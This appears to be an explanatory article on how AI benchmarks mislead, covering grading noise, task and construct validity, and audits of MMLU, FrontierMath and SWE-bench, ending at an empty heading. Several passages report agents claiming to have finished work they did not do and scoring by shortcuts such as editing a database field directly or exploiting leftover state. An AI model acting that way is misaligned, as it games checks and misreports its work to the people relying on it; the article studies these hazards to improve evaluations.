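# Common Ways AI Evaluations Go Wrong: Noisy Data, Impractical Tests, Shortcuts and Too Little Difficulty

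## How an AI evaluation works and four ways it misleads

An AI evaluation is a test of an AI system, made up of a set of tasks, a way to run the system on them, and a rule for scoring the results. A benchmark is a fixed evaluation that many developers run to compare their systems. Some benchmarks consist of exam-style questions with one right answer each. Others give longer jobs, such as repairing a program or dealing with a customer, to an agent, which is a model that acts over many steps with tools. The public usually sees the result as a single number, the percentage of tasks passed.

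Buyers and developers of AI both act on evaluation results. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US standards agency NIST, links good evaluation practice to decisions about buying and installing AI. In interviews for *From Values to Benchmarks* (2026), City of Amsterdam staff said raw scores would incline them to pick the highest-scoring model, although they struggled to connect those scores to their own work. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which describes faults in a popular coding benchmark, warns that flawed evaluations can misrepresent safety cases (a developer's arguments that a system is safe enough to use) and affect research priorities. According to *A five step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, the 2026 International AI Safety Report found that evaluations often fail to anticipate real-world performance, either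 because results are inflated or because the test setting differs from the real one.

Scores mislead in four common ways, all of which can affect a single small task. The data or the grading may be noisy, the tasks may be ones that no practitioner needs done, the system may earn points without doing the task, or the tasks may be so easy that every system passes.

### From prompt to score

Suppose an online shop wants to know whether an AI agent can handle its customer service, so its engineers write an evaluation of 50 tasks. Each task is one problem, with its inputs and criteria for success. In one task, a customer named Dana has ordered the same headphones twice by mistake and wants to cancel the later order, number 4417, which has not shipped. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is a real benchmark of this kind, built at the software company Sierra, with simulated customers and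 a tool for cancelling pending orders.

The harness is the software that sets up the tasks, runs the system on them and collects the scores. For Dana's task, it loads a copy of the shop's order database and gives the agent a policy document with three rules: cancel only orders that have not shipped, check who the customer is, and get a clear yes before changing anything. The agent also gets tools for looking up a customer, reading an order and cancelling one. A second language model plays Dana, following instructions that the agent never sees.

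The agent asks for a name and postcode, looks up the account, finds two orders for headphones and asks which one Dana means. It reads the order back, Dana agrees, and the agent calls the cancellation tool with the number 4417. Then it tells Dana that the order is cancelled. This single attempt by one system at one task is called a trial. The harness saves a transcript of the trial, which contains every message, tool call and intermediate result as well as the final output.

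The grader then decides whether a trial succeeded. It can be an answer key, a program's tests, another model or a person. Here it is a short program that checks the database against an answer key, in which order 4417 has the status "cancelled" and every other order is unchanged. The program ignores the agent's closing message, because agents sometimes claim to have done work they haven't done. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) calls this "false success". If Dana's agent writes that it has cancelled the order but the database shows that it hasn't, the program correctly fails the trial.

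The harness repeats all this for the other 49 tasks and reports the share that passed. With a single attempt per task, this share is called pass@1. The shop may care more about consistency, since it will meet Dana's problem many times a day. To measure this, Yao and colleagues proposed pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k attempts at a task, averaged over tasks. An agent that succeeds nine times out of ten on every task has a pass@1 of 90% and a pass^8 of about 43%. Both numbers describe a model together with the software that carries out its actions. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a practical guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, stresses this point. A model that does badly inside one such program may do better inside another.

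### False passes and false fails

Graders sometimes reject a correct result (a false fail), which lowers the score, and sometimes accept a wrong, incomplete or dishonest one (a false pass), which raises it.

Finding a false fail or a false pass requires a more reliable verdict than the grader's. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat et al., 2026) uses verdicts from experts who read the whole record of a trial. The paper calls a false fail (the grader fails a trial that the experts pass) a "false negative" and a false pass (the reverse) a "false positive". This method is reliable only to the extent that the experts agree with one another, which depends on the task. Anthropic recommends writing tasks on which two experts in the field would independently reach the same verdict.

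A little algebra shows what grading errors do to a score. Let T be the share of tasks that an agent really completes, a the share of its real successes that the grader rejects, and b the share of its real failures that the grader accepts. The reported score S is then:

S = T(1 − a) + (1 − T)b

If a and b are both 10%, an agent that really completes 80% of the tasks scores 74%, and one that completes 70% scores 66%. The two kinds of error partly cancel, so neither score looks alarming, but the gap between the agents shrinks from ten points to eight. In general, the true gap is multiplied by 1 − a − b, provided the grader makes errors at the same rates for both agents.

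That condition often matters more than the errors do. Suppose there are no false fails, and the weaker agent gets a false pass on half of its failures while the stronger one gets none. The weaker agent then scores 85% and the stronger one 80%, so the shop buys the weaker agent.

Which error does more harm depends on how the score will be used. False passes are the bigger risk for a shop choosing an agent. In a test of whether a model can break into computer networks, a low score suggests the model is safe, so false fails would make a dangerous model look harmless.

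### The four failures in Dana's task

The first problem is noise. If the engineer who writes the key types 4471 instead of 4417, every agent that cancels the right order fails. If the order has already shipped and the key requires a cancellation that the policy forbids, an agent that refuses gets a false fail, and one that breaks the rule gets a false pass. Real benchmarks contain such mistakes. *τ-bench (airline, clean)*, a trimmed version of one part of τ-bench, leaves out tasks whose keys required forbidden cancellations. The benchmark's makers have since added a broad set of community fixes to the original tasks, as Sierra's *Advancing agent benchmarking to knowledge and voice* describes. Vague instructions can also cause false fails. If the cancellation tool asks for a reason, Dana never gives one, and the key accepts only "ordered by mistake", an agent that enters "no longer needed"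 fails through no fault of its own.

Chance is another source of noise. The agent and the model playing Dana are both language models, which choose their words partly at random. In one trial Dana mentions the date of the second order. In the next she says only "the headphones", and the agent guesses and cancels the wrong order. The grader is right to fail that trial, but it would be a mistake to judge the agent's general ability by it, because the agent might succeed in eight attempts out of ten. Running more trials reduces the effect of chance, but it doesn't fix a wrong answer key, which produces the same wrong verdict every time.

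Now suppose that the key is right and the engineers run plenty of trials. Dana may still be a poor stand-in for the shop's customers. She knows what she wants, answers every question, and could have cancelled the order herself on the website. People like her hardly ever write in, and those who do are customers with lost parcels, refunds sent to a closed account, or three problems at once and little patience. An agent could pass all 50 tasks and be no use to them. The shop's evaluation lacks what NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from an international network of government AI institutes, calls external validity, meaning that results under test conditions generalise to real-world conditions.

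This failure is hard to detect because an auditor who checked all 50 keys would find no false passes or false fails. It also isn't obvious whether the score is too high or too low. Cooperative customers make the test easier than the job, but a test can also be harder, for instance if it doesn't let the agent pass a difficult case to a human colleague.

An agent can also score the point without cancelling anything. If the harness does not reset the database between trials, an earlier trial may already have cancelled order 4417. The database then matches the key before the conversation begins, and an agent that sends an empty reply passes. Anthropic has seen a similar fault in its own evaluations, where leftovers from earlier trials gave the model an unfair advantage. An agent with a general tool for editing the database could also change the status field to "cancelled" without calling the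 cancellation tool, which would also have stopped the parcel and sent the refund. A grader that compares only the status accepts this. In the variant where the order has shipped and the agent should refuse, the correct final database is unchanged, so an agent that does nothing matches it. Vaghasiya and colleagues list unchanged state among the sources of false positives.

Each of these is a shortcut, a way to score on a task without using the ability the shop wanted to test. Contamination, the presence of an evaluation's tasks or answers in a model's training data, makes another shortcut possible. If Dana's task was in the training data, the model may simply recall the number 4417.

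Finally, the evaluation may work properly but its tasks may be too easy. If three agents all score 100%, the shop learns that each can cancel a simple order, but not which agent is best. NAAIMES calls such an evaluation saturated, because its scores no longer separate the strongest models. A test on which every agent scores zero is equally useless for comparing them. A perfect score is also weak evidence of reliability. An agent that randomly fails one task in a hundred still has about a 60% chance of passing 50 in a row, but in a shop with a thousand cancellations a day, it would fail about ten times daily. Anthropic points out that saturated evaluations still have one use. If a score that has long been near 100% drops after an update, something has broken.

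### Task, outcome and construct validity

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) names the two properties that Dana's task loses when these things go wrong. Task validity means that an agent can complete the task if and only if it has the capability that the evaluation targets. Outcome validity means that the grade correctly shows whether the agent completed the task.

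The two shortcuts with order 4417 show the difference between task validity and outcome validity. If the harness doesn't reset the database after an earlier trial, the order ends up in the right state, but the agent needed no ability to get it there, so task validity fails. If the agent edits the status field, the grader passes the trial even though Dana's parcel still goes out, so outcome validity fails, as it does with the mistyped key. Because of the "if" in "if and only if", task validity also fails when a capable agent can't complete the task, for example because the cancellation tool always returns an error.

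Checking a database does not guarantee outcome validity. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that passing their own benchmark may be necessary but not sufficient for success. For example, an agent might change an order without getting the customer's explicit consent, which breaks the policy but leaves the database the same as if the agent had asked.

An evaluation can have both properties and still support a wrong conclusion. Construct validity is a wider idea, the degree to which a score reflects the ability people take it to measure. The concept comes from psychological testing. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) explains that researchers in that field needed tests for things they could not verify directly, such as personality. *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science* (Keller, Steed and Bergman) gives the current example of claims about a system's "mathematical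 reasoning" that rest on its accuracy at answering mathematics problems.

The construct validity of the shop's score depends on what the shop concludes from it. "This agent can cancel an unshipped order for a cooperative customer" is a modest claim, and sound tasks and grading are nearly enough to support it. To claim "This agent is good at customer service," the shop would also need tasks that cover all the important parts of the job (what Bean and colleagues call content validity) and resemble the setting in which the agent will work (ecological validity). If the tasks fall short, the shop can write better ones or claim less. Saturation fits this scheme less neatly, because a test that every agent passes may be entirely valid for the modest claim but too easy to show which agents are better.

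Several kinds of evidence help show how often real evaluations fail in these ways. Experts who audit items one at a time can count wrong answer keys and unfair graders, but they may learn little about whether anyone needs the tasks done. Repeated runs measure how much a score varies by chance. In adversarial audits, researchers try to score without doing the work. If they succeed, a shortcut exists, but finding out how often agents use it requires transcripts of ordinary trials. Comparisons with practitioners' real work test whether scores reflect performance on the job. Tracking scores over time shows when a benchmark no longer distinguishes between systems, but scores alone can't show whether a rise came from better skills or contamination. Most of the practical rules, such as resetting the database before every trial, come from builders' experience, but one team's success with a rule is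 not a controlled test of it.

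## Audits of questions and answer keys

People write answer keys, often for hundreds or thousands of questions, and they make mistakes. To find and fix these, auditors pick out suspect questions, ask experts to answer them again, and correct or drop the faulty ones. The experts' time is the main cost, and benchmarks can be large. MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark of academic subjects, has 14,000 questions across 57 fields, according to Sang Truong's *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*. Auditors therefore often use models to narrow the list first. *Fantastic Bugs* sorts the faults into ambiguous questions, wrong keys and grading errors, such as a grader that rejects "4.00" because the key has "4".

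### Picking the suspects

*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested models on statistics exams with a total of 73 multiple-choice questions and carried out a small audit of this kind before analysing the results. It took every question that no more than one model got right and checked it against the original exam materials. Two answer keys were wrong, both in a high-school exam. One key said that a study supported neither type of statistical inference, when it supported inference to a population. The other listed three sampling methods in the wrong order. The remaining flagged questions had correct keys, but some were hard, some depended on an image, and some referred to other questions that the models couldn't see.

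A low pass rate is therefore a crude signal of a faulty question, and it helps to look at which wrong answer the models chose. If a question is just too hard, their answers should be somewhat spread over the wrong options, but if they all choose the same one, they may be right and the key wrong. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined this on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU with more than 12,000 questions. All 37 models in the study missed the same 160 questions. If the models had picked at random among the nine wrong options, the most popular one would have drawn about 23% of them, or eight models. On seven questions, at least 36 of the 37 chose the same option. Six of those seven were faulty, because the key was wrong or more than one option was correct. Most of the 160 questions, however, had a correct key.

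### The MMLU audits

In the largest earlier audit of MMLU, fourteen experts re-annotated 3,000 questions by hand to produce a corrected subset called MMLU-Redux. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) reports errors in more than 9% of the questions they examined and estimates that 6.49% of the whole benchmark is faulty. Error rates varied widely by subject. In virology, 57% of the examined questions had errors, including 30% with a wrong answer key and 15% that were unclear.

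In a preprint of 1 December 2026, Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder started from the models' answers instead (EconoTimes, *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions*, 2026). They gave 5,406 MMLU questions to twelve models, four each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and found 69 on which all twelve gave the same answer and the key had a different one. The MMLU-Redux experts had already resolved 34 of these. Yue and Vance found wrong keys for 29 of the other 35 and could not settle the remaining six. The key was wrong in all 63 resolved cases, and the models' shared answer was right in 61 of them. Of the other two questions, one had no fully correct option, and the experts preferred a different option from the models' for the second.

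One question asks what happens to US net exports and GDP when someone imports an entertainment system made in China. According to the answer key, both fall. All twelve models answered that net exports fall and GDP stays the same, which is the textbook answer, because an import is not part of domestic output.

When all twelve models oppose an MMLU answer key, the key is nearly always wrong, as it was in 63 out of 63 cases. But unanimity misses most errors. The MMLU-Redux experts had already corrected the keys to 85 of the 5,406 questions, and the models unanimously opposed the old key on only 34 of them, missing the other 51, or 60%. If the method catches the same 40% of errors everywhere, the 63 confirmed cases imply about 160 wrong keys in the whole set, or roughly 3% of the questions. This rough estimate is more than twice the number of errors confirmed through unanimity.

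### What agreement between models can miss

Some of the missed errors are on questions where the models disagree with one another. A single dissenting model breaks unanimity, and ambiguous questions tend to produce disagreement. An auditor can catch more of these errors by requiring only, say, ten of twelve models to agree, but this also produces more false alarms.

Other errors go undetected however low the threshold for flagging a question. If the answer key contains a common misconception and the models repeat it, their wrong answers are marked correct. An auditor who reviews only recorded failures will never find these false passes, so the audit can only raise scores. It may also favour the models used to flag questions, because a wrong key is found when those models answer correctly, but not when only other models do.

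Agreement among answers can also flag keys that are correct. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) studied medical questions on which eight candidate answers all agreed. On MedQA, the answers were unanimous for 59% of questions, and 13.4% of the unanimous answers were wrong. On MedMCQA, 22.3% of the unanimous answers were wrong. On MedXpertQA, a set of expert-level questions, the answers were unanimous for only 29% of questions, but 79% of the unanimous answers were wrong.

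How difficult the questions were for the models can explain why these figures differ from the MMLU result. In a set of 1,000 questions with 50 wrong keys, the models would unanimously disagree with 20 of those keys at the rate that Yue and Vance's figures suggest. If the models almost never share a mistake on the 950 questions with correct keys, nearly every unanimous disagreement points to a wrong key. On MedQA, though, the models unanimously gave a wrong answer to about 8% of all questions. At that rate, they would also unanimously disagree with 76 of the correct keys, and only about one in five unanimous disagreements would point to a wrong key. Agreement between models is therefore good evidence against a key only when the models can easily answer the questions.

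Retrieved counter-evidence may help auditors decide which flagged questions the experts should check first. *Unanimously Wrong* also asked models the questions again with this evidence in the prompt. This overturned 14% to 26.5% of the wrong unanimous answers on three benchmarks, but only 3.3% to 5.5% of the correct ones. Telling the models to play devil's advocate, without any evidence, overturned none of 746 answers. Most wrong answers didn't change even with the counter-evidence, so this method can't replace the experts.

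Checking only suspicious questions can find errors in an answer key, but estimating how many it contains also requires checking a random sample of the other questions. The estimate is reliable only if reviewers notice the errors in the questions they check.

### The FrontierMath audit

FrontierMath is a benchmark of several hundred unpublished mathematics problems, ranging from undergraduate to research level, run by the research group Epoch AI. More than 60 mathematicians helped develop it, and expert mathematicians reviewed each problem. Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024), in *FrontierMath*, reported that second reviews of a random subsample had found errors in about 1 in 20 problems. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) reported that the estimate at the original release was 7%. In 2025, Epoch knew of uncorrected errors in only 2%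 of problems, and used 10% as a cautious estimate of the error rate.

The true figure was several times higher. On 11 May 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that Epoch believed most of the flags were valid. After a human review, Epoch released a corrected version on 12 June. The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* gives the counts:

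| | Original problems | Corrected | Removed | Share affected | Left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 43% | 295 |
| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 38% | 43 |
| Total | 350 | 135 | 12 | 42% | 338 |

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) calls the errors in FrontierMath "small but critical". Reviewers may have missed them because they read the solutions without working the problems from scratch. A reviewer can agree with every idea in a long solution and still overlook a slip that changes the final number. Solving the problem independently would expose the slip, but a typical problem takes a specialist several hours and the hardest take days, which few reviewers can spare. This is a guess, but it would also explain why the errors came to light in 2026. When the benchmark came out, no model solved more than 2% of it, so a model's disagreement with the key was no reason to doubt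 the key. Errors can stay hidden longer in harder benchmarks because there is no quick way to check the answers until models can solve the problems.

In January 2026, Epoch AI repaired a public sample problem whose statement contained a mistake, so the correct answer to the problem as written differed from the one in the key. Several models had been giving that correct answer, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, but the grader could not distinguish their responses from ordinary wrong answers.

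The faults also undermine an inference that Epoch drew from the old version. In October 2025 it pooled more than 100 runs of various models and found that 57% of the private problems in Tiers 1–3 had been solved at least once. It estimated that more runs would raise this to 70% at most. Allowing 10% for errors, it concluded that about 20% of the problems were probably out of reach for the models of the day. To check this, Epoch gave GPT-5 a hundred more attempts at each of ten unsolved problems, and it solved none. Wrong answer keys would explain that result just as well as difficulty would, since a model can't match a wrong key by reasoning correctly. With 43% of Tiers 1–3 faulty, many of the problems that seemed too hard for the models may have gone unsolved because of errors in the benchmark.

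Scores rose for all models after the correction. Before it, the best results in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* were 52.4% on Tiers 1–3 and 39.6% on Tier 4, both from GPT-5.5 Pro. On the corrected version, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4. Part of the difference is due to Fable 5 being a newer and stronger model. But if no model could score on a faulty problem, the highest possible score on the old Tiers 1–3 was about 57%, so GPT-5.5 Pro's 52.4% meant it had solved around 91% of the sound problems.

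Outsiders cannot repeat the audit because Epoch has made only twelve of the problems public. Later scores offer some reassurance about Tier 4. LLM Reference's *FrontierMath Tier 4* lists a run by Epoch in September 2026 in which OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol scored 100% on the corrected private set. The problems have large or complicated answers that are nearly impossible to guess, so a model that matches every key has probably derived the same answers as the mathematicians, unless it had already seen them. That possibility is harder to rule out for an OpenAI model than for another company's, because OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has access to part of it.

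### Why errors matter more as models improve

A benchmark can carry a few wrong keys for years without much harm and then become misleading when models get better, although nobody has changed a question. Suppose that 5% of the items have wrong keys, and that the grader marks every correct answer to them as wrong. Suppose also that a model never matches a wrong key by accident. If the model solves a share p of the sound items, its recorded failures are made up of the broken items, 5% of the total, and the sound items it really gets wrong, which are 95% × (1 − p). The share of its failures that falls on broken items is therefore:

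0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95(1 − p))

| Sound items solved | Reported score | Share of failures on broken items |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 57% | 12% |
| 80% | 76% | 21% |
| 90% | 85.5% | 34% |
| 98% | 93.1% | 72% |

A developer who reads the 80% model's failures will mostly find real weaknesses. With the 98% model, nearly three-quarters of the failures come from errors in the benchmark, and training the model to fix those failures would teach it wrong answers.

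Progress also becomes hard to see. If a new model halves the real failure rate on sound items from 2% to 1%, its recorded failure rate falls only from 6.9% to about 6%, even though users would meet half as many mistakes. Researchers who want to measure reliability need cleaned question sets because they are studying the last few failures.

If a share e of a benchmark's items are broken, half of a model's failures fall on them once its failure rate on sound items drops to e / (1 − e). With 5% of items broken, a model reaches this point when it solves about 95% of the sound items. With 42% broken, as on the old FrontierMath, it reaches this point when it solves only 28% of them. This assumes that every fault turned a right answer into a recorded failure, which may be too harsh. Still, a benchmark with that many errors becomes misleading long before any model comes near the top score.

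On multiple-choice questions with a wrong answer key, a model that guesses will on average score higher than a model that knows the answer. If there are four options, the guessing model will pick the wrongly keyed one a quarter of the time, while the model that knows the answer never will.

### When rankings survive bad keys

People who defend flawed benchmarks usually argue that benchmarks exist to compare models, and that a comparison can be right even if every score is wrong. FrontierMath supports this argument. Errors affected 42% of its problems, but Epoch found that models ranked similarly on the corrected version.

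The history of benchmarks also supports the reply. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) introduces Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist who has studied where benchmarks went wrong and why they have driven progress anyway. Hardt calls them "the mistake that made machine learning". The magazine's example of a benchmark that changed the field is ImageNet, an image classification test on which a neural network beat other algorithms by a wide margin in 2012. Besiroglu and colleagues thought ImageNet's error rate was comparable to the 1 in 20 they had found in FrontierMath. Errors at that rate made little difference when the margin was so wide, because researchers needed only the order of the scores to tell which method was better.

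Errors that affect all models equally shrink the gaps between their scores but don't by themselves change the ranking. If 5% of items are broken, a true gap of ten points becomes 9.5. The ranking still holds if that gap is large enough to distinguish from chance.

Errors in an answer key can matter even if they leave the ranking of models unchanged, because many people rely on the absolute score. A buyer may require 95%, or a developer may have promised extra safeguards once a model passes some level on a test of dangerous abilities. The errors can also affect whether a forecast turns out right. In October 2025, Epoch's projections had FrontierMath scores reaching 70% in the first half of 2026. Claude Fable 5 had scored 87% on the corrected Tiers 1–3 by 12 June. On the old version, if the faulty problems really were unscorable, no model could have reached 70%, and the forecast would have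 been wrong.

Rankings are also less reliable among models with similar scores. When Epoch repaired two Tier 4 problems in January 2026, five models turned out to have solved one of them, but only two of the five, GPT-5.2 Pro and GPT-5.2 (high), also solved the other after its repair. The tier has 48 private problems, so each is worth about two percentage points, which is enough to change the order of two models with close scores. Epoch re-ran the second problem only for models that had scored above 10% on the tier, which was sensible but meant that weaker models didn't get another attempt.

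A benchmark's overall ranking of models can also be sound while its ranking in one subject is close to noise. The MMLU-Redux experts found wrong answer keys for 30% of the MMLU virology questions they examined, so a hospital choosing a model for infectious diseases could be misled by the virology scores.

Wrong answer keys distort rankings most when some models have memorised them. A model that reasons well should do poorly on questions with faulty keys, since its correct answers don't match. The MMLU-Redux researchers compared models' performance on faulty and sound questions in the seven subjects with the most errors, and took answers marked correct on the faulty ones as possible evidence that the models had memorised MMLU during training. Such memorisation, a form of contamination, means that errors no longer affect all models equally. Suppose that 5% of keys are wrong. A model that solves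 94% of the sound questions and has memorised nothing scores 89.3%. A weaker model that solves only 90% of them but has memorised all the wrong keys scores 90.5% and ranks first.

Wrong keys can help to show that a model has seen the answers. If a model gives the same wrong answer as the key much more often than chance would predict, it has either made the same mistake as the person who wrote the key or seen the key. The first explanation is often plausible on a multiple-choice test, because there are only a few ways to be wrong. When the answer is a twelve-digit number, a match is much stronger evidence that the model has seen the key. Auditors who correct a key therefore have a reason to keep the old one.

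## Audits of the tests that grade code

Programmers can fix the same bug in more ways than an answer key could list. Coding benchmarks therefore grade by running tests, which are short programs that call the repaired code and check what it does. These tests can be too strict and reject correct repairs, or too loose and accept incorrect ones. Audits have found many examples of both problems in two of the most widely used coding benchmarks.

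### From a bug report to a hidden test

SWE-bench, released in 2023, takes its tasks from 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub, a website where programmers develop software together. Users report faults there by opening "issues". A developer who fixes one submits a "pull request", which contains the new code and usually some tests. For each resolved issue in SWE-bench, the agent gets the text of the issue and the code as it stood before the fix. It then writes a patch, which is a set of edits to the code, without seeing the tests.

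OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains that the harness runs two sets of tests on the patched code. The first set fails on the old code and passes with the developer's fix, so it should show whether the fault is gone. The second set passes before and after the fix, and shows whether the patch has broken anything else. The agent gets credit only if its patch passes both sets.

The trouble is mostly with the first set. The developer wrote those tests to check one particular fix and had no reason to make them fair to someone who had read only the issue. A test may call a function that the developer had just written, or require an error message to match word for word. This does no harm in the project itself, where a fix and its tests arrive together, but it means the tests can reject other correct fixes.

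In one SWE-bench task, a user of the scikit-learn library reports that the "copy" setting has no effect. The developers had decided to retire the setting, and their test checks for a warning that says so. An agent that makes the setting work fixes the reported problem but fails the test. To pass, it must add a warning with the developers' exact wording, which they settled in a discussion the agent can't read.

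OpenAI tried to remove such tasks in 2024. It had 93 software developers screen 1,699 of the benchmark's tasks, with three people reviewing each, and dropped a task if any of the three saw a serious problem. The reviewers flagged 61.1% of the tasks for tests that might reject valid solutions and 38.3% for vague descriptions. In all, 68.3% of the tasks failed the screening, though OpenAI admitted that the filter was probably too strict. It chose 500 of the remaining tasks and called them SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o's best score rose from 16% on the old benchmark to 33.2% on the new one. Some of the increase came from an easier mix of tasks, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, as would be expected if the screening had removed impossible tasks.

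### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

The filter was not strict enough. By early 2026 the best score on Verified had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from flaws in the models or in the benchmark. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports OpenAI's audit of the 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked every flaw they reported.

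The auditors found material flaws in 59.4% of the 138 problems. In 35.5%, the tests required implementation details that a correct fix did not need. In 18.8%, the tests checked features that the description did not mention. Another 5.1% had other flaws.

The 59.4% applies only to the 138 problems that OpenAI audited. It comes to about 82 broken problems, or 16% of the 500 in the benchmark. OpenAI deliberately looked among the failures, where broken problems are more common. It did not audit the other 362 problems, so 16% is a minimum.

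A correct patch can fail the task pylint-4551 because it names a function differently from the developer's patch. Pylint checks Python code, and it comes with a program, pyreverse, that draws diagrams of how code is organised. A user noticed that pyreverse ignored type hints, the labels Python programmers use to declare that a value is, say, text, and wanted those types to appear in the diagram. The developer's pull request did this with the help of a new function called `get_annotation`. The hidden test file starts by importing that function, but the issue doesn't mention it. If an agent writes the same logic under another name, Python can't find `get_annotation` and stops with an error before running any test in the file.

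The benchmark's description of sympy-18199 includes only one of the three issues that its tests cover. SymPy is a mathematics library, and its function `nthroot_mod` looks for numbers whose nth power leaves a given remainder after division. The description contains a user's report that the function missed the root zero in some cases. The tests come from the developer's pull request, which fixed this and two other reported issues. In OpenAI's runs, models often fixed the issue in the description but failed the tests for the others.

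If no model could pass the 82 flawed problems, the highest possible score on Verified would be about 84%, but models do pass some of them. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged nearly impossible, which OpenAI took as a sign that the model had memorised fixes during training.

Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, searched all 500 tasks in Verified for overly strict tests. They gave two models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, each task's description and tests and asked whether every reasonable correct fix would pass. They flagged a task only if both models answered no. On 206 tasks with known answers, this method caught 89% of those that human auditors had found too strict and wrongly flagged 4% of the sound ones. Across the full benchmark, it flagged 117 tasks, or 23%. The top 30 submissions on the benchmark's leaderboard solved an average of 31% of the flagged tasks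 and 88% of the others.

The flagged tasks may also be harder, and a failed patch may simply be wrong, so neither that gap nor a failed patch proves that the tests are unfair. Aggarwal and Hu therefore had Claude Opus 5.5 loosen test requirements that the task description didn't specify. The new tests still had to fail on the unrepaired code and pass with the developer's fix. They then regraded 2,186 leaderboard patches that had failed only the tests for the fix itself, and 61% passed.

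Loosening a test lets more patches pass even when the original test was fair. As a control, the researchers forced the model to loosen tests on tasks that neither judge had flagged, and 29% of the patches that had failed those tests then passed. When the model could choose, it left all the unflagged tests unchanged. Counting every patch that passed only after loosening as correct would add 33 to 60 solved tasks to each of the top 30 submissions, but this is an upper limit because some of those patches are surely wrong. In one case, the loosened test would accept any absolute file path that named pylint, including a useless one. Opus 5.5, the model that loosened the tests, was also one of the two judges, so its decisions about what to loosen were not an independent check on the flags.

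An auditor can get firmer evidence by writing a counterexample. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) applies this method to SWE-Gym, a collection of similar tasks for training. When a model flags a test as possibly too strict, a coding agent must write a "witness", a patch that follows the description but differs from the developer's fix in the suspect detail. The agent then runs the tests on it. If the witness fails, the auditor has a concrete example of a false fail, though someone must still judge whether the witness is correct.

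### The replacement had the same problem

After its February audit, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark from the company Scale AI with longer tasks in several programming languages. The benchmark's task descriptions include a list of requirements and the names of new functions, which should prevent failures like the one in pylint-4551. The best score on the 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

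In July 2026, OpenAI published an audit of those 731 tasks and withdrew the recommendation. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious, based on the instructions, the tests and models' attempts. OpenAI then reviewed the flagged tasks in two ways. In one review, AI agents investigated each task several times inside its code repository, and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the other, five experienced engineers examined each task and formed a view before seeing the filter's analysis. They found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%. OpenAI's final estimate was about 30%.

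The audit found four kinds of flaw. Some tests were too strict about the implementation, and others checked too little of the requested feature, so incomplete work could pass. Some descriptions left out requirements that the tests enforced and that nobody could reasonably infer, and others pointed towards the wrong behaviour. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that in one OpenLibrary task, the description specified one space but the test required two, so an agent that followed the instructions would fail.

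Models must have passed some of the tasks that the agents' review found broken. Those tasks made up 27.4% of the benchmark, so a model that failed them all could have scored at most about 73%, and models had already reached 80%. Tests that check too little explain only some of the difference, since the review named them as the main fault in just 4.1% of the benchmark. Models must also have guessed some of the unstated details, remembered them, or found the developers' fix in the files they were given.

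OpenAI may also have missed lenient tests. Its filter relied partly on traces of failed attempts, and a test that checks too little seldom produces a failure. The engineers named low coverage as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, more than twice the agents' figure. Months before OpenAI's audit, an outside reviewer used Claude to examine 100 randomly chosen Pro tasks, and the main complaint was leniency. One task required that users be able to register with an invitation and no email address, but its tests always supplied an address. The reviewer also found a test that required incorrect behavior. A bug in the flipt project had once made its "is not one of" rule behave exactly like "is one of", and the benchmark used a test from before the fix, so a correct patch would fail.

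Scale AI then repaired the benchmark. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) report in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* that they changed 391 of the 731 tasks and discarded another 89, for a total of 66%. This isn't an estimate of how many tasks were broken, because for 223 of the changed tasks, the only specific change was to files that control the grading, for instance to make the harness run only the relevant tests instead of the whole project's tests. The category closest to OpenAI's main complaint, tests that depend on something the description never states, covers 141 tasks, or 19% of the benchmark.

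The repair team added missing requirements to the descriptions and never changed a test to fit a description. If a test depended on how the developers happened to write their code, the team dropped the task, because stating the requirement would have given away the solution. A second engineer, who had seen neither the old task nor the developers' fix, then had to solve each repaired task from its new description.

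One repair added a missing sentence to the description of a task from vuls, a security scanner. The task involves a Mac application in a folder called "Sample.app" whose proper name the scanner can't read. The test requires the name "Sample", but the old description said to preserve names exactly and didn't mention removing ".app", so agents reported "Sample.app" and failed. No agent in Scale's earlier runs had solved the task, but all five systems in the comparison solved it once the description included the rule about ".app". Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the tasks in the full repaired benchmark.

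### Datacurve's error rates

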